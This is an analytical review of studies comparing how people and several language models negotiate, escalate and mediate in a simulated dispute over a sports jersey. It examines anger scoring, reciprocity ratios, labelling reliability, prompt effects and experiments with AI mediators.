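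Gemini's low average score difference of 13.5 points may reflect its many walk-aways rather than unusually even deals. Kwon and colleagues wonder whether its outcomes were overly balanced or less satisfying. But if they counted a walk-away as a tie, as KODIS did, 53 per cent of Gemini's disputes contributed a zero to the average. In the deals Gemini did reach, the two sides' scores would then have differed by about 29 points on average, compared with 39 for people and 25 for GPT-4.1, so its deals would not be the most even.

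Claude's average difference of 34.5 points is almost identical to people's 33.9, but the resemblance may be superficial. In the 2026 study, Claude's buyers finished about 24 points ahead of its sellers, other things equal, while human buyers finished about six points ahead. Lopsided deals between people must therefore have favoured the seller nearly as often as the buyer, whereas Claude's mostly favoured the buyer. GPT-4o mini's sellers finished about 34 points ahead of its buyers. A negotiator that does well as the buyer and badly as the seller has no single level of toughness, and averaging its results over both roles would hide the difference.

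### Anger

All four models expressed more anger than people did. Claude expressed the most, even though it had the most human-like strategy by the study's measure and almost never walked away. Kwon and colleagues scored the anger in each turn from 0 to 1 using EmoBERTa, a classifier for emotion in conversation. They then rescaled each conversation to a standard length and took the area under the curve of its scores. This is close to a simple average, so a conversation doesn't count as angrier just because it is longer.

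They also print one of Claude's dialogues with the score for each turn, and its area works out at 0.66, almost exactly Claude's average. The two sides complain about each other's reviews, and the seller quotes the words "LIAR AND A CROOK" back at the buyer. But they also acknowledge each other's concerns, trade offers in nearly every turn and reach a deal after eleven messages. When the buyer writes "I understand we both feel hurt" and offers to remove a review in return for an apology, the classifier gives the turn 0.83. When the seller expresses sympathy about the nephew but refuses to apologise or give a refund, the score is 0.15.

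The first message doesn't seem five times angrier than the second. The classifier may be reacting to words about insults and hurt, many of which come from the story in the prompt. A model that keeps referring to the story would then score as very angry even while negotiating politely. The GPT-4.1 dialogue in the paper seems more hostile, with a seller who complains of "unreasonable demands" and "stubbornness", yet GPT-4.1 had a much lower average. Two dialogues are too few to settle the question, and Claude's may be angrier on the whole, but its 0.65 is weak evidence that it is a hostile negotiator.

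The study also used dynamic time warping to compare how anger rose and fell. This method stretches one curve along the time axis to fit another, then measures the remaining mismatch. On this measure, GPT-4.1 was closest to people and GPT-4.1-mini furthest. Like the strategic behavior gap, the score is an absolute difference between two averages, so it has the same weakness.

GPT-4.1 was also closest to people in how far the two speakers adapted their wording to each other. Which model is "most human" therefore depends on the measure. Kwon and colleagues counted words in categories that should relate to interests, rights and power, such as politeness, affiliation and power itself. By this measure, Gemini was closest to people and Claude was furthest away, although Claude's moves would lead one to expect the opposite. They take this as a sign that word choice doesn't capture strategy. It could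 also mean some of the move labels are wrong.

### How far to trust the labels

GPT-4.1 labelled the moves in all five sets of dialogues, one from people and four from the models. Kwon and colleagues checked its labels on 25 of the human dialogues. Three people had already marked GPT-4o's labels for those 25 dialogues as right or wrong. The three agreed well with each other, scoring at least 0.81 for every category on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but they could have agreed this well even if GPT-4o's labels were often wrong.

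GPT-4.1 matched the corrected labels 81 per cent of the time, the same rate as GPT-4o. It did best on facts and proposals, and worst on positive expectations and interests. Its F1 score, which falls when a label is missing or appears in the wrong place, was 0.88 for facts and 0.67 for positive expectations.

The corrected labels began as GPT-4o's answers, so the 81 per cent partly measures agreement between two models from the same company. For example, a seller's message that a bad review is damaging the business could be a statement of concern (interests) or an accusation (power), and the judges might well have accepted either label. GPT-4.1 would then be marked right for choosing GPT-4o's label and wrong for choosing the other, even though both are defensible.

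A bigger gap in the checking is that people wrote all 25 dialogues, while the models' turns are often denser. In one turn of the printed GPT-4.1 dialogue, the seller accuses the buyer of bad faith, offers a partial refund if the buyer removes a review, refuses to apologise and warns that otherwise both will get nothing. GPT-4.1 may label such a turn better or worse than a person's short, badly punctuated message, and it may label its own writing differently from Claude's. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that they didn't review the labels at full scale.

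If labelling errors are equally common in every set of dialogues, they mostly blur real differences, and the models would be even less like people than they appear. Errors that are more common in one model's dialogues could create a false difference, but they could hardly account for the largest contrasts in the 2026 percentages. Proposals are among the easier moves to recognise, and mislabelling would have to be extremely one-sided to turn a human-like share of 21 per cent into Gemini's 47.

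Labelling errors can distort the results for power moves more because these moves are rare. If a model makes five real threats in a hundred moves, and the annotator also mistakes five complaints for accusations, the model's measured share of power moves doubles. Such an error could account for much of the difference between Gemini's 12 per cent and people's 5, and a much smaller error could reverse the order of people and Claude. Labelling all five sets cost about $35, so repeating this with an annotator model from another company would be a cheap check. A better check would be to have people label some of each model's dialogues without seeing a suggested answer, although the first attempt at this failed even on dialogues that people had written.

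## How models respond to cooperative and hostile turns

The share of threats a model makes doesn't show whether it starts quarrels or only responds to them. Kwon and colleagues looked at replies in their 2026 study, using 500 disputes between two copies of GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls "GPT-4"), 250 between copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 250 between copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the same 248 human conversations as in 2025. They ran GPT-4o mini first and added the other two models later, with fewer disputes for practical reasons. A dispute between models ended when one side accepted an offer or walked away, or after 25 rounds.

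### Replies to offers and threats

The averages come from the paper's bar chart. The last row is the difference between the two rows above it, in percentage points.

| | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative reciprocity | 69.2% | 89.8% | 73.7% | 88.5% |
| De-escalation ratio | 89.3% | 98.2% | 68.8% | 86.0% |
| Competitive reciprocity | 34.8% | 13.1% | 26.4% | 48.8% |
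| Escalation ratio | 22.7% | 10.9% | 16.5% | 41.7% |
| Extra competitiveness after a competitive turn | 12.1 | 2.2 | 9.9 | 7.1 |

Claude and GPT-4o mini responded to cooperation with cooperation about nine times out of ten, compared with seven for people. Gemini did so only slightly more often than people. The models differed much more in hostility than in cooperation. GPT-4o mini answered 42 per cent of non-competitive turns competitively, nearly twice the human rate, while Claude did so about half as often as people. Claude also included something non-competitive in almost every reply to a competitive turn.

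The intercepts in the paper's regression tables could also be mistaken for average rates. They are the predicted values for a speaker who scores zero on every personality trait and whose partner does too. A score of zero was presumably impossible on the questionnaire people answered, so the human intercepts don't describe any real person, and the one for de-escalation is 105 per cent. Read as average rates, the escalation intercepts, 29 for people and 31 for GPT-4o mini, would make the two look almost the same.

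De-escalation is the least informative of the four ratios. People and GPT-4o mini score about the same on it, although GPT-4o mini competes far more. This is probably because a reply with both a threat and an offer counts towards both de-escalation and competitive reciprocity. For GPT-4o mini, the two ratios add up to 135 per cent, so at least 35 per cent of its replies to competitive turns contained both kinds of move. The minimum is 24 per cent for people and 11 per cent for Claude.

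A stricter measure is the share of competitive turns that got a reply with no competitive move. This share is at most 87 per cent for Claude, 69 for Gemini, 65 for people and 51 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini ranks second on this measure even though it has the lowest de-escalation ratio. Its escalation and de-escalation ratios add up to only 95 per cent, so some competitive turns apparently got no reply that counted, perhaps because one side made a threat and then left.

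GPT-4o mini's mixed replies also make it look less aggressive than its escalation ratio suggests. Only 19 per cent of its moves are competitive, but they are spread across more than 40 per cent of its turns. The paper's text says that GPT-4o mini consistently used more power, but the heat map shows that it made threats and accusations about as often as people and appealed to rules much more often. Many of its "escalations" may therefore have been messages like "Our policy is clear, but I could offer you half." In the 1998 experiment by Brett, Shapiro and Lytle, negotiators could cite a rule or make a threat without the usual escalation if they raised interests in the same remark. An offer isn't quite a statement of interests, but it may soften a message similarly.

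After a cooperative turn, people competed 23 per cent of the time and Gemini 17 per cent. After a competitive turn, these rates rose to 35 and 26 per cent, about one and a half times as high. GPT-4o mini's rate rose only from 42 to 49 per cent, and Claude's from 11 to 13. GPT-4o mini and Claude were the most and least competitive of the four groups, but how often they competed seems to have depended little on whether the last message was hostile. Kwon and colleagues interpret GPT-4o mini's high competitive reciprocity as "heightened sensitivity to adversarial cues", but a sensitive negotiator should compete much more after a threat than after an offer.

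The study's way of counting turns may understate how differently GPT-4o mini responds to competitive and non-competitive turns. If a turn with both a threat and an offer counts as both types, a reply to it enters both ratios and pulls them together. GPT-4o mini produced many such turns and was arguing with a copy of itself, so it also replied to many of them. Claude seems to have mixed the two less, so its results should be less affected.

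It is also unclear whether models return cooperation or simply cooperate all the time. A seller who ended every message with "How about half your money back?" would have a cooperative reciprocity and a de-escalation ratio of 100 per cent, even without reading the buyer's messages. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how often models cooperate after an uncooperative turn, which none of the four ratios measures.

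*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) supports the idea that models respond less to their partners than people do, though it studied foraging rather than disputes. People and language-model agents chose among nine levels of risk, with greater rewards at higher levels, first alone and then with a partner. When paired, both people and agents compromised, with the cautious partner taking more risk and the bold one taking less. But the agents considered their partner's preferences less consistently than people did, and they didn't adjust to each other reciprocally, as people did. The cautious agents also gave up more than the bold ones, while among people the bold gave up more.

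Each of the three models negotiated only with a copy of itself, so we don't know how any of them would treat a more hostile opponent. Only 7 per cent of Claude's moves were competitive, so its negotiators had little hostility to respond to. A better-controlled test would give every model the same conversation from a real KODIS dispute, ending with a hostile message, and label each model's next turn. This would also separate a model's first response from the escalation or truce that two copies create together.

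### The order of moves over a dispute

Kwon and colleagues divided each dialogue into five stages and measured the mix of moves in each. They found that people open with facts and most models with proposals. People rarely made threats or appealed to rules at any stage. GPT-4o mini appealed to rules at a steady, high rate, and Gemini made proposals throughout, along with many power and residual moves.

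The order of Claude's moves was closer to that of people's. In a dialogue between two Claudes published by Kwon and colleagues, the first few messages are largely an argument about whether the listing named Kobe Bryant. The seller tells the buyer to "check your screenshots if you have any proof". From the fifth message on, nearly every message contains an offer or a statement of what the speaker cares about. They settle on removing both reviews and an apology from the seller, with no refund.

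People and models may differ less in their timing than the five stages suggest. In Kwon and colleagues' 2025 study, human disputes lasted about five and a half rounds and Gemini's lasted nearly twelve, so each of the five equal stages covers about one round for people and more than two for Gemini. A concession in the second round falls mostly in the second stage of a typical human dispute but in the first stage of a typical Gemini one. Timing concessions from the first message would show whether models concede sooner or just continue for longer afterwards.

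The rules also differed. People had to exchange eight messages before they could submit a formal offer, whereas models could apparently submit one at every turn. People could still suggest a deal in the chat, but they had less reason to hurry, and the disputed listing was an obvious thing to discuss in the meantime. They also finalised the agreement in a separate menu, which left the last chat messages free for "OK" and "thank you". This may explain some of the increase in residual moves at the end of human disputes.

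*LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a separate study, compared how rigidly people and several small OpenAI models held their positions in price bargaining. On its rigidity index, people scored between 0.64 and 0.72. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, so it hardly resisted at all, but GPT-4o mini scored 0.74 as a seller, slightly above people. GPT-4o mini therefore doesn't seem to have a fixed habit of conceding early, even if it often does so in the jersey dispute.

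### Buyers and sellers

Sellers escalated more than buyers in all four groups. The regressions code buyers as −1 and sellers as +1, so the difference between the roles is twice the printed coefficient. Among people, for example, the escalation coefficient is 8.25, so the difference is 16.5 percentage points. The table shows the differences for escalation and for five kinds of move. Results in brackets could easily be due to chance.

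| Seller minus buyer, in percentage points | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation ratio | +16.5 | +13.7 | +6.6 | +22.4 |
| Rights | +16.6 | +5.4 | (+0.9) | +15.2 |
| Power | −2.4 | +6.9 | +6.6 | +8.6 |
| Proposals | −13.1 | (+2.8) | −24.8 | −31.8 |
| Concessions | +3.2 | (−1.3) | −7.5 | +10.7 |
| Interests | −3.8 | −7.9 | −6.5 | −17.3 |

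(The figures for single moves seem to count the turns that contain each move. If they were shares of all moves, the differences across the nine labels would cancel out, and they don't.)

Adding the coefficient to a group's average gives a rough escalation ratio for its sellers, and subtracting it gives one for its buyers. By this estimate, human sellers escalated 31 per cent of the time and human buyers 14 per cent. The figures for sellers and buyers respectively were 53 and 30 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 20 and 13 for Gemini, and 18 and 4 for Claude. GPT-4o mini's buyers escalated about as often as human sellers, and Claude's sellers escalated only a little more than human buyers.

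Hale and colleagues' scenario gives sellers an easy way to escalate. Sellers are told that they have already explained that all sales are final, while the buyer has a grievance but no comparable rule to cite. Under the IRP coding, a seller who answers polite questions only by repeating this policy escalates every time.

The policy could account for the whole difference between the roles among people. Human sellers appealed to rights much more than buyers did, and this gap was about as large as the gap in escalation. They made slightly fewer threats and accusations than buyers. The policy can't explain the models' results as easily, because all three models also made more threats and accusations as sellers, and these accounted for almost all of Gemini's increase. It isn't clear why the models reversed the human pattern. The seller's story includes a suspicion that the customer is trying to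 extort a lower price, but in the buyer's story the seller lies and removes Bryant's name from the site, which seems at least as good a reason to accuse someone.

To test directly whether model sellers make more threats because they have a rule to quote, the researchers could give the buyer a written money-back guarantee and remove the seller's no-refund rule, keeping the rest of the story the same. If buyers then escalated more than sellers, having a rule to quote would explain most of the present difference. If model sellers still made more threats, something else about how models play sellers would have to be the cause.

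Gemini's buyers and sellers also differed in an unusual way. Its buyers made many more proposals, while the share of turns with residual moves was about 23 percentage points higher for its sellers. The buyers may have kept making offers that the sellers rejected with little comment. A bare refusal would probably be labelled residual because it doesn't fit any of the other labels well. This is a guess, but it would help explain why Gemini's disputes were so long, and it would fit the finding that its sellers returned cooperation about 34 percentage points less often than its buyers.

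The combined competitive ratio barely differs between sellers and buyers in any group, possibly because it describes the whole conversation rather than one speaker. In all four groups, a trait has nearly the same coefficient whether it belongs to the speaker or the partner, as would happen if both speakers received the same score. In that case, the ratio couldn't show even a large difference between the roles.

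### Personality prompts

Each step up in agreeableness lowered Gemini's score by 4.5 points, GPT-4o mini's by 4.4 and Claude's by 2.5. Each trait has six levels, so if the regression treats them as evenly spaced, the most agreeable Gemini would score about 22 points lower than the most disagreeable one. Agreeableness also made GPT-4o mini and Claude escalate less often. Claude's escalation rate fell by 2.5 percentage points per step, which is a large drop for a model that escalated only 11 per cent of the time.

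Part of the effect on scores could come from how Kwon and colleagues set the models' priorities. In the human data, more agreeable people cared more about apologies, so they gave more agreeable models a greater weight on apologies too. Scores depend on these weights, so if apologies are harder to get than the other items, a model with a greater weight on them will score lower even if it reaches the same deal.

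No trait predicted people's scores, but the human estimates aren't very precise. For agreeableness, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2.6 to +4.0 points, which just includes Claude's effect of −2.5, although the human and model scales differ. The trait effects on people's moves aren't very convincing either. Six measures of moves and replies, each tested against five traits of the speaker and five of the partner, give 60 tests. Five are significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about three.

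Kwon and colleagues say that GPT-4o mini and Gemini were more likely to leave when the two negotiators' personalities differed a lot, but their regression doesn't seem to support this. In GPT-4o mini's results for staying in the negotiation, the coefficient is −0.18 for the speaker's openness and +0.18 for the partner's. The two coefficients for every other trait are also equal and opposite, and the intercept is zero. This would be expected if the data included only disputes that ended in a walk-away, each with one speaker who left and one who stayed. The finding would then be about which of the two left. With GPT-4o mini, the negotiator with the more open profile left more often, and with Gemini, the one with the more neurotic profile did.

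Claude's personality results depend on which table one reads. In the main text, no trait significantly affects how Claude reciprocates. In the appendix, more agreeable Claudes return cooperation more often and hostility less often. The appendix also puts the seller-buyer difference in Claude's competitive reciprocity at about 19 percentage points, compared with 26 in the main table. The two agree on escalation, so the figures for Claude in the role table above aren't affected by this particular conflict. (The appendix also describes all three sets of model dialogues as the work of Claude, which is surely a copying error.)

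It would be surprising if agreeableness had no effect, because the adjectives used to prompt for it also describe ways of negotiating. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), which also includes a refund negotiation, lists "cooperative" among the adjectives for high agreeableness and "argumentative" and "hostile" among those for low agreeableness. Kwon and colleagues drew their adjectives from a different list, but the same reasoning applies. A model with such words in its prompt has in effect been told which moves to make, whereas agreeable people have no such instructions and can act out of character when someone accuses them of dishonesty.

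Instructions to be disagreeable may also change a model's behavior more than instructions to be agreeable. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) found that agreeableness was the only Big Five trait whose adjectives significantly changed how agents communicated, and that the effect came mainly from low agreeableness. According to the paper, developers already train models to be cooperative, so asking for more cooperation changes little. If this also holds in disputes, a few very disagreeable profiles could produce most of a model's hostile turns. Reporting the escalation ratio separately for each level of agreeableness would show whether they did.

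### The prompt and the "transactional" style

Kwon and colleagues describe the models' reliance on proposals and concessions as a more transactional style than people's, but they had instructed the models to trade in the prompt. The table lists which parts of the setup might explain which results.

| Part of the setup | Results it could produce |
|---|---|
| Offer at least one compromise or concession when rejecting an offer | More proposals and earlier concessions, high cooperative reciprocity, high de-escalation |
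| Negotiate over at least three issues | More proposals, less argument about the listing |
| Change strategy if the other side clearly refuses something | More concessions, longer disputes |
| Sample dialogues | Whatever opening and order of moves the samples have |
| Mostly random priorities | Easier trades between issues |

The first rule is the most relevant to cooperative reciprocity. Suppose the buyer proposes a full refund in return for removing a bad review. A seller who follows the rule can accept, or can refuse and offer something else, so even a refusal has to include a cooperative move. Someone who followed the rule perfectly would answer almost every proposal with cooperation, whatever their natural style. Claude and GPT-4o mini came close to this, with reciprocity rates of about 90 per cent. The rate for people, who were free to answer "No", was 69 per cent.

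The models didn't always follow their instructions. In the printed Claude dialogue, the buyer offers to reconsider a review if the seller removes theirs and apologises, and the seller replies only that the listing never mentioned Bryant. Gemini's cooperative reciprocity of 74 per cent suggests that it ignored the rule fairly often. Some apparent differences in negotiating style between the three models may therefore be differences in how closely they follow instructions.

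The priorities may matter as much as the rules. In the 2026 study, Kwon and colleagues assigned priorities at random, apart from the link between agreeableness and apologies, but human priorities weren't random. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* reports that buyers in KODIS put an average of 57 of their 100 points on the refund. The human sellers in its own experiment put 39 on refusing it, more than on anything else. People therefore tended to clash over the refund, the item both sides cared about most.

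If each of the five issues were equally likely to be a model's top priority, both sides would rank the refund first in only one pair in 25. The other pairs would have more opportunities to trade one thing for another. In the printed Claude dialogue, the buyer says that an apology matters most and never asks for the refund at all. A person with 57 points at stake would probably have mentioned it. (In the 2025 paper, Kwon and colleagues describe drawing priorities from the human distribution instead. If so, the two studies' prompts differed in an important way.)

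Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested a rule much like the one about trade-offs, requiring agents to state what they would concede and what they wanted in return before making an offer. The rule made individual turns look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Their agents bargained over several attributes of a deal rather than a dispute, but the result shows that a sentence in the prompt can change the kinds of moves a model makes without making it a better negotiator. The number of proposals in the jersey dispute could have increased for the same reason.

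People also had some guidance. When they divided up their points, they saw a reminder that people usually can't get everything they want in a dispute, and the chat screen displayed a request to stay on topic and try to resolve their issues. These hints are mild compared with a requirement to offer a compromise, but they mean the human data don't show how people negotiate without prompting.

The shared prompt can't fully explain these results. Claude had the same instructions as the other two models, yet a fifth of its moves were about facts, so the prompt didn't prevent models from arguing about the listing. The published instructions also don't call for threats or appeals to rules. This makes it harder to attribute GPT-4o mini's high escalation ratio to the trade-off rule, which should, if anything, have made competitive replies less common. The sample dialogues could still have affected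 either result, because a model may copy their tone as well as their structure.

Kwon and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt nearly constant, and they acknowledge that small changes in its wording or order might change the models' behaviour. To separate the prompt's effects from the model's, they could run each model with and without the strategy rules, the sample dialogues and the personality adjectives, in all eight combinations. With 250 disputes per combination, each model would need 2,000 dialogues. Labelling them would cost around $60 at the 2025 study's rate of about three cents per dialogue. Every combination should use priorities drawn from real buyers and sellers, and random priorities should be tested separately.

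Versions without personality adjectives are especially important because researchers often give every simulated negotiator a profile. For example, *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) assigns profiles to both sides of a price negotiation. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) has a better design because its buying-and-selling game includes a control with no assigned personality, alongside personas such as competitive and selfish ones.

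If Claude's proposals fell from 32 per cent of its moves towards people's 21 per cent without the rules, its "transactional" style would come mostly from the prompt. It would be much more plausible to attribute the style to Claude if the share stayed at 32 per cent. The researchers could also give human participants the models' rules and sample dialogues, since people who had to offer a compromise with every refusal might look transactional too.

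## Models as opponents and mediators in disputes with people

So far, every model in the jersey dispute has argued with a copy of itself. KODIS also includes 749 disputes between a person and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. These could show whether a model negotiates differently with a human opponent, but nobody seems to have published a comparison with the human pairs. Hale and colleagues analysed only disputes between two people, and Kwon and colleagues excluded the GPT-4 conversations from their 2026 study.

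### The GPT-4 disputes in KODIS

After reading the story, participants entered an online waiting room. Anyone who still had no partner after seven minutes chatted with GPT-4, which played the missing role. The instructions implied that the partner was a person without stating it. Afterwards, participants said whether they thought their partner was human, and then learned the truth.

Participants weren't randomly assigned, and the two groups differ. Hale and colleagues report that two-thirds of the people paired with GPT-4 were American, compared with 53 per cent of those in human pairs. Canadians made up 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Everyone paired with GPT-4 had also just waited seven minutes, which may have worsened their mood.

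The order of speaking also differed, since the buyer always wrote first in human pairs but GPT-4 wrote first in either role. A human buyer facing GPT-4 therefore replied to the seller's opening message instead of starting with a complaint. Buyers in KODIS tend to start angrier than sellers, so this could change the tone of the whole dispute. The fairest comparison would use only disputes in which GPT-4 played the buyer and match people by country.

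### Mediation judged by onlookers

More published work covers models as mediators, which try to help two disputants reach an agreement. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read KODIS disputes between people, one exchange at a time. After each exchange, the model rated the need for a mediator from one to ten and wrote a message to the two sides. The ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that ended in agreement. They were also higher when the disputants reported more frustration.

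The researchers then compared GPT-4's messages with those of novices recruited online, who had read the same finished disputes and chosen where to step in. Each of 106 judges read one dispute and both interventions, without knowing which was GPT-4's. GPT-4's intervention was judged more effective by 71 of them, and the novice's by 35. The judges rated GPT-4 7.4 out of 10 for making a resolution more likely, and the novices 6.3. They also preferred GPT-4's timing and its reasons for stepping in. The researchers had published an early version of this work in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (2025).

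The judges saw only 20 disputes in total, and the novices weren't trying especially hard to write good messages, because their bonus depended on stepping in when a dispute was going to fail and staying out otherwise. More importantly, no disputant read these messages, and advice that looks sensible to an onlooker could still annoy someone who has just been accused of dishonesty.

In a second study, Hale and colleagues put a novice mediator into 98 live disputes between two people. The novices didn't seem to help much. Disputes ended in agreement 81 per cent of the time when the mediator said something and 77 per cent when the mediator stayed silent, a difference well within chance. GPT-4o then read each transcript without the mediator's messages and marked where it would have stepped in. The half of disputes in which the novice's timing was closest to GPT-4o's ended in impasse 11 per cent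 of the time, against 29 per cent for the other half, though the underlying trend wasn't quite significant (p = 0.08).

It would be easy to conclude that people mediate better when they act more like GPT-4o, but the way the researchers measured timing suggests another explanation. They used the earth mover's distance, which keeps a running total of the human's interventions minus the model's and adds up the size of that total after every message:

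distance = Σᵢ |Σⱼ≤ᵢ (xⱼ − yⱼ)|

Here xⱼ is 1 if the human stepped in after message j and 0 otherwise, and yⱼ is the same for the model. If the human steps in after message 4 and the model after message 6, the distance is 2. If neither steps in, the distance is zero, which counts as perfect agreement. A friendly dispute that needs no mediator can therefore have a distance of zero and also end well, even if mediation has no effect. In a bitter dispute, GPT-4o might step in six times and the novice only once, which produces a large distance in a conversation that was likely to fail anyway.

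The researchers also compared GPT-4o's reasons for stepping in with the novice's, using only disputes in which the novice stepped in. Impasses were significantly less common when the reasons matched more often. This comparison avoids the problem of silent mediators, but some disputes may be easier to interpret and therefore easier to settle.

### A model mediating live

In an experiment published in September 2026, a model mediated disputes over a jersey as they happened. People in the United States played the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Each of the 164 disputes had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. In the AI mediator, a small, fast model decided after each message whether to step in, and when it did, a larger model wrote to the disputants.

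| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |
| Impasse | 47% | 58% | 54% |

The AI and human mediators differed most clearly in their use of trade-offs. The AI suggested one after more than a third of the disputants' messages, over five times as often as the human mediators did. In one example, it gave the two sides a choice: the buyer could apologise in return for the removal of the seller's review and a 20 per cent store credit, or return the jersey for a full refund. A human mediator wrote only that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises."

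It is less clear how much these suggestions achieved. The AI mediator did better than the human ones when the two sides' priorities left more room for trades. This interaction was significant for the seller's points (β = 0.39, p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (β = 0.27, p = 0.16), and narrowly missed significance for their combined score (β = 0.37, p = 0.056). The regressions compared the AI only with human mediators, so they don't show that it beat having no mediator. The researchers also say further studies are needed to confirm whether the trade-off suggestions caused the gains.

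The AI mediator seemed to calm the sellers. GPT-4.1 scored the emotion in each message, and the researchers combined anger, fear and sadness into one measure. The sellers' average on this measure fell from 0.24 just before the AI's interventions to 0.18 just after, a drop of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. It didn't fall significantly after human interventions. People sometimes calm down by themselves after an angry message, so the researchers also had the small model mark where it would have intervened in disputes that had no mediator. Sellers didn't calm down significantly at those points either, which strengthens the evidence that the AI's interventions had an effect.

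Joy and compassion also rose after the AI's messages, from 0.09 to 0.14. But the three conditions didn't differ significantly in this respect (p = 0.11), so we can't conclude that the AI was better than a human mediator at encouraging positive emotion.

Two of the three emotions in the negative measure, sadness and fear, may be mostly noise. GPT-4.1's labels for 50 messages correlated moderately with ratings from 255 people on anger (0.58), but hardly at all on sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). When the researchers tested anger separately, the difference between conditions was not quite significant (p = 0.07). A calmer message also doesn't show that the seller made fewer competitive moves.

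The mediators had no detectable effect on the impasse rate. If they made no difference, the three rates would still differ at least this much about half the time (p = 0.53). But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI mediator compared with no mediator runs from an impasse rate about 25 percentage points lower to one 11 points higher.

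All three impasse rates are high. Hale and colleagues studied 98 disputes between two people with a human mediator, and about a fifth ended in impasse. When GPT-4o played the buyer and a person mediated, 58 per cent did. With no mediator, GPT-4o's disputes reached impasse 54 per cent of the time, three times the 18 per cent for human pairs in KODIS. These are different experiments with different participants, so they can't replace a controlled comparison, but the gap is too large to be chance.

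GPT-4o may have been a stubborn or hostile buyer. Sellers may also have guessed that they were arguing with a machine and decided that an agreement wasn't worth the effort. Knowing which side walked away would help distinguish these explanations. Walk-away rates varied widely between models in Kwon and colleagues' 2025 study, so we have no reason to expect all models to have the same rate against people.

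### Mediators and parties

A model that mediates well between other people may still escalate a dispute in which it is a party. As a mediator, it has no refund or reputation at stake, and nobody has accused it of lying. Its instructions are to help both sides agree, while a model playing the seller gets a list of things to win and a no-refund policy to quote.

The IRP coding would count "How about a full refund if the buyer removes the review?" as a proposal, and so as a cooperative move, whether the mediator or the seller said it. But the mediator gives up nothing by suggesting it, while a seller who cares most about keeping the money gives up a great deal. A high rate of trade-off suggestions from a mediator is therefore little evidence of how readily the same model would concede.

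GPT-4o mini escalated much more as a seller than as a buyer, although most of the prompt was the same. Moving from seller to mediator is a larger change because it removes the conflict of interest. To test the effect of role directly, researchers could give one model the same angry message from a KODIS buyer, once as the seller and once as the mediator, and compare the replies. They could also give the mediator a stake, such as a share of the seller's points, and see whether its suggestions began to favour the seller.

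### How people bargain with an AI

The high impasse rate with GPT-4o raises the question of whether people treat an AI opponent differently. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) studied this with 78 people at the University of Osaka. The task was deal-making rather than a dispute, with no story and no insults. Each person played ten rounds of a game in which two players divide 100 points. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses it, they make a counteroffer, and if the first player refuses that, the first player makes a final offer. If that is refused too, both get nothing.

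Delay is expensive. The first player's points shrink to 60 per cent of their value at each new stage and the second player's to 40 per cent. If both cared only about their own points, the first player would open by offering 16:

- At the last stage, the first player could keep almost everything, which would be worth 36 by then (100 × 0.6 × 0.6).
- At the second stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, also worth 36 (60 × 0.6), and would keep 40, worth 16 (40 × 0.4).
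- An opening offer of 16 is therefore just enough for the second player to accept.

Almost nobody offered so little. A third of the participants played against other people. Another third knowingly played against GPT-5.4, whose points were worth nothing to anyone. In the last third, an AI's points could benefit a person, because each participant had a 50 per cent chance of receiving what an AI had earned against another participant instead of their own earnings.

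| | Opponent is a person | Opponent is an AI | Opponent is an AI whose points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers by people | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Games without agreement | 8% | 2% | 0% |

People offered an AI about three and a half points less than a person, and proposed an even split a third as often. When the AI's points could benefit someone else, people offered it no more on average, but they accepted nearly all of its unequal offers. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position outweighed any concern for the unseen beneficiary. The second player, by contrast, had to decide whether to punish an unequal offer at another person's expense.

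The payment rule makes the second result more convincing. Because participants' own points counted only half the time, refusing an offer cost them less on average. People who thought only about money and revenge should therefore have refused more often, not less. Being generous also cost the first players less, yet they weren't more generous. The instructions didn't state that an opponent's points might go to another participant, so people had to infer this from the rule about their own pay. Most understood the rule, but many said it hadn't strongly affected their decisions.

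Overall, people were about equally willing to accept unequal offers from a person and from an AI with no beneficiary. In the last five rounds, though, they rejected people's unequal offers more often than the AI's. They also reported being less angry and disappointed with the AI and retaliating less against its unfair offers. But in an earlier experiment with a simpler game, cited by Fu and colleagues, people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than those from a person. The Osaka result may therefore depend on the game. It also needs repeating, because each group had only 26 people, mostly students.

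Games against the AI also failed less often than games between people, whereas jersey disputes with GPT-4o failed far more often than human ones. So an AI opponent doesn't consistently make agreement more or less likely. In the Osaka games, delay was costly, which encourages both sides to settle, and the players had no insults to forgive before they could agree.

### How people's behaviour can change a model's

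If people are less generous to an AI but also less angry with it, a model may show a different pattern against people than against a copy of itself. Less anger should mean fewer threats for the model to answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, competed after 26.4 per cent of competitive turns and 16.5 per cent of non-competitive ones. At those rates, it would compete in about 21.5 per cent of its replies to a partner who was competitive half the time, and about 17.5 per cent if the partner was competitive only a tenth of the time. Gemini would look more peaceful with the second partner even though it responded to each kind of turn in the same way.

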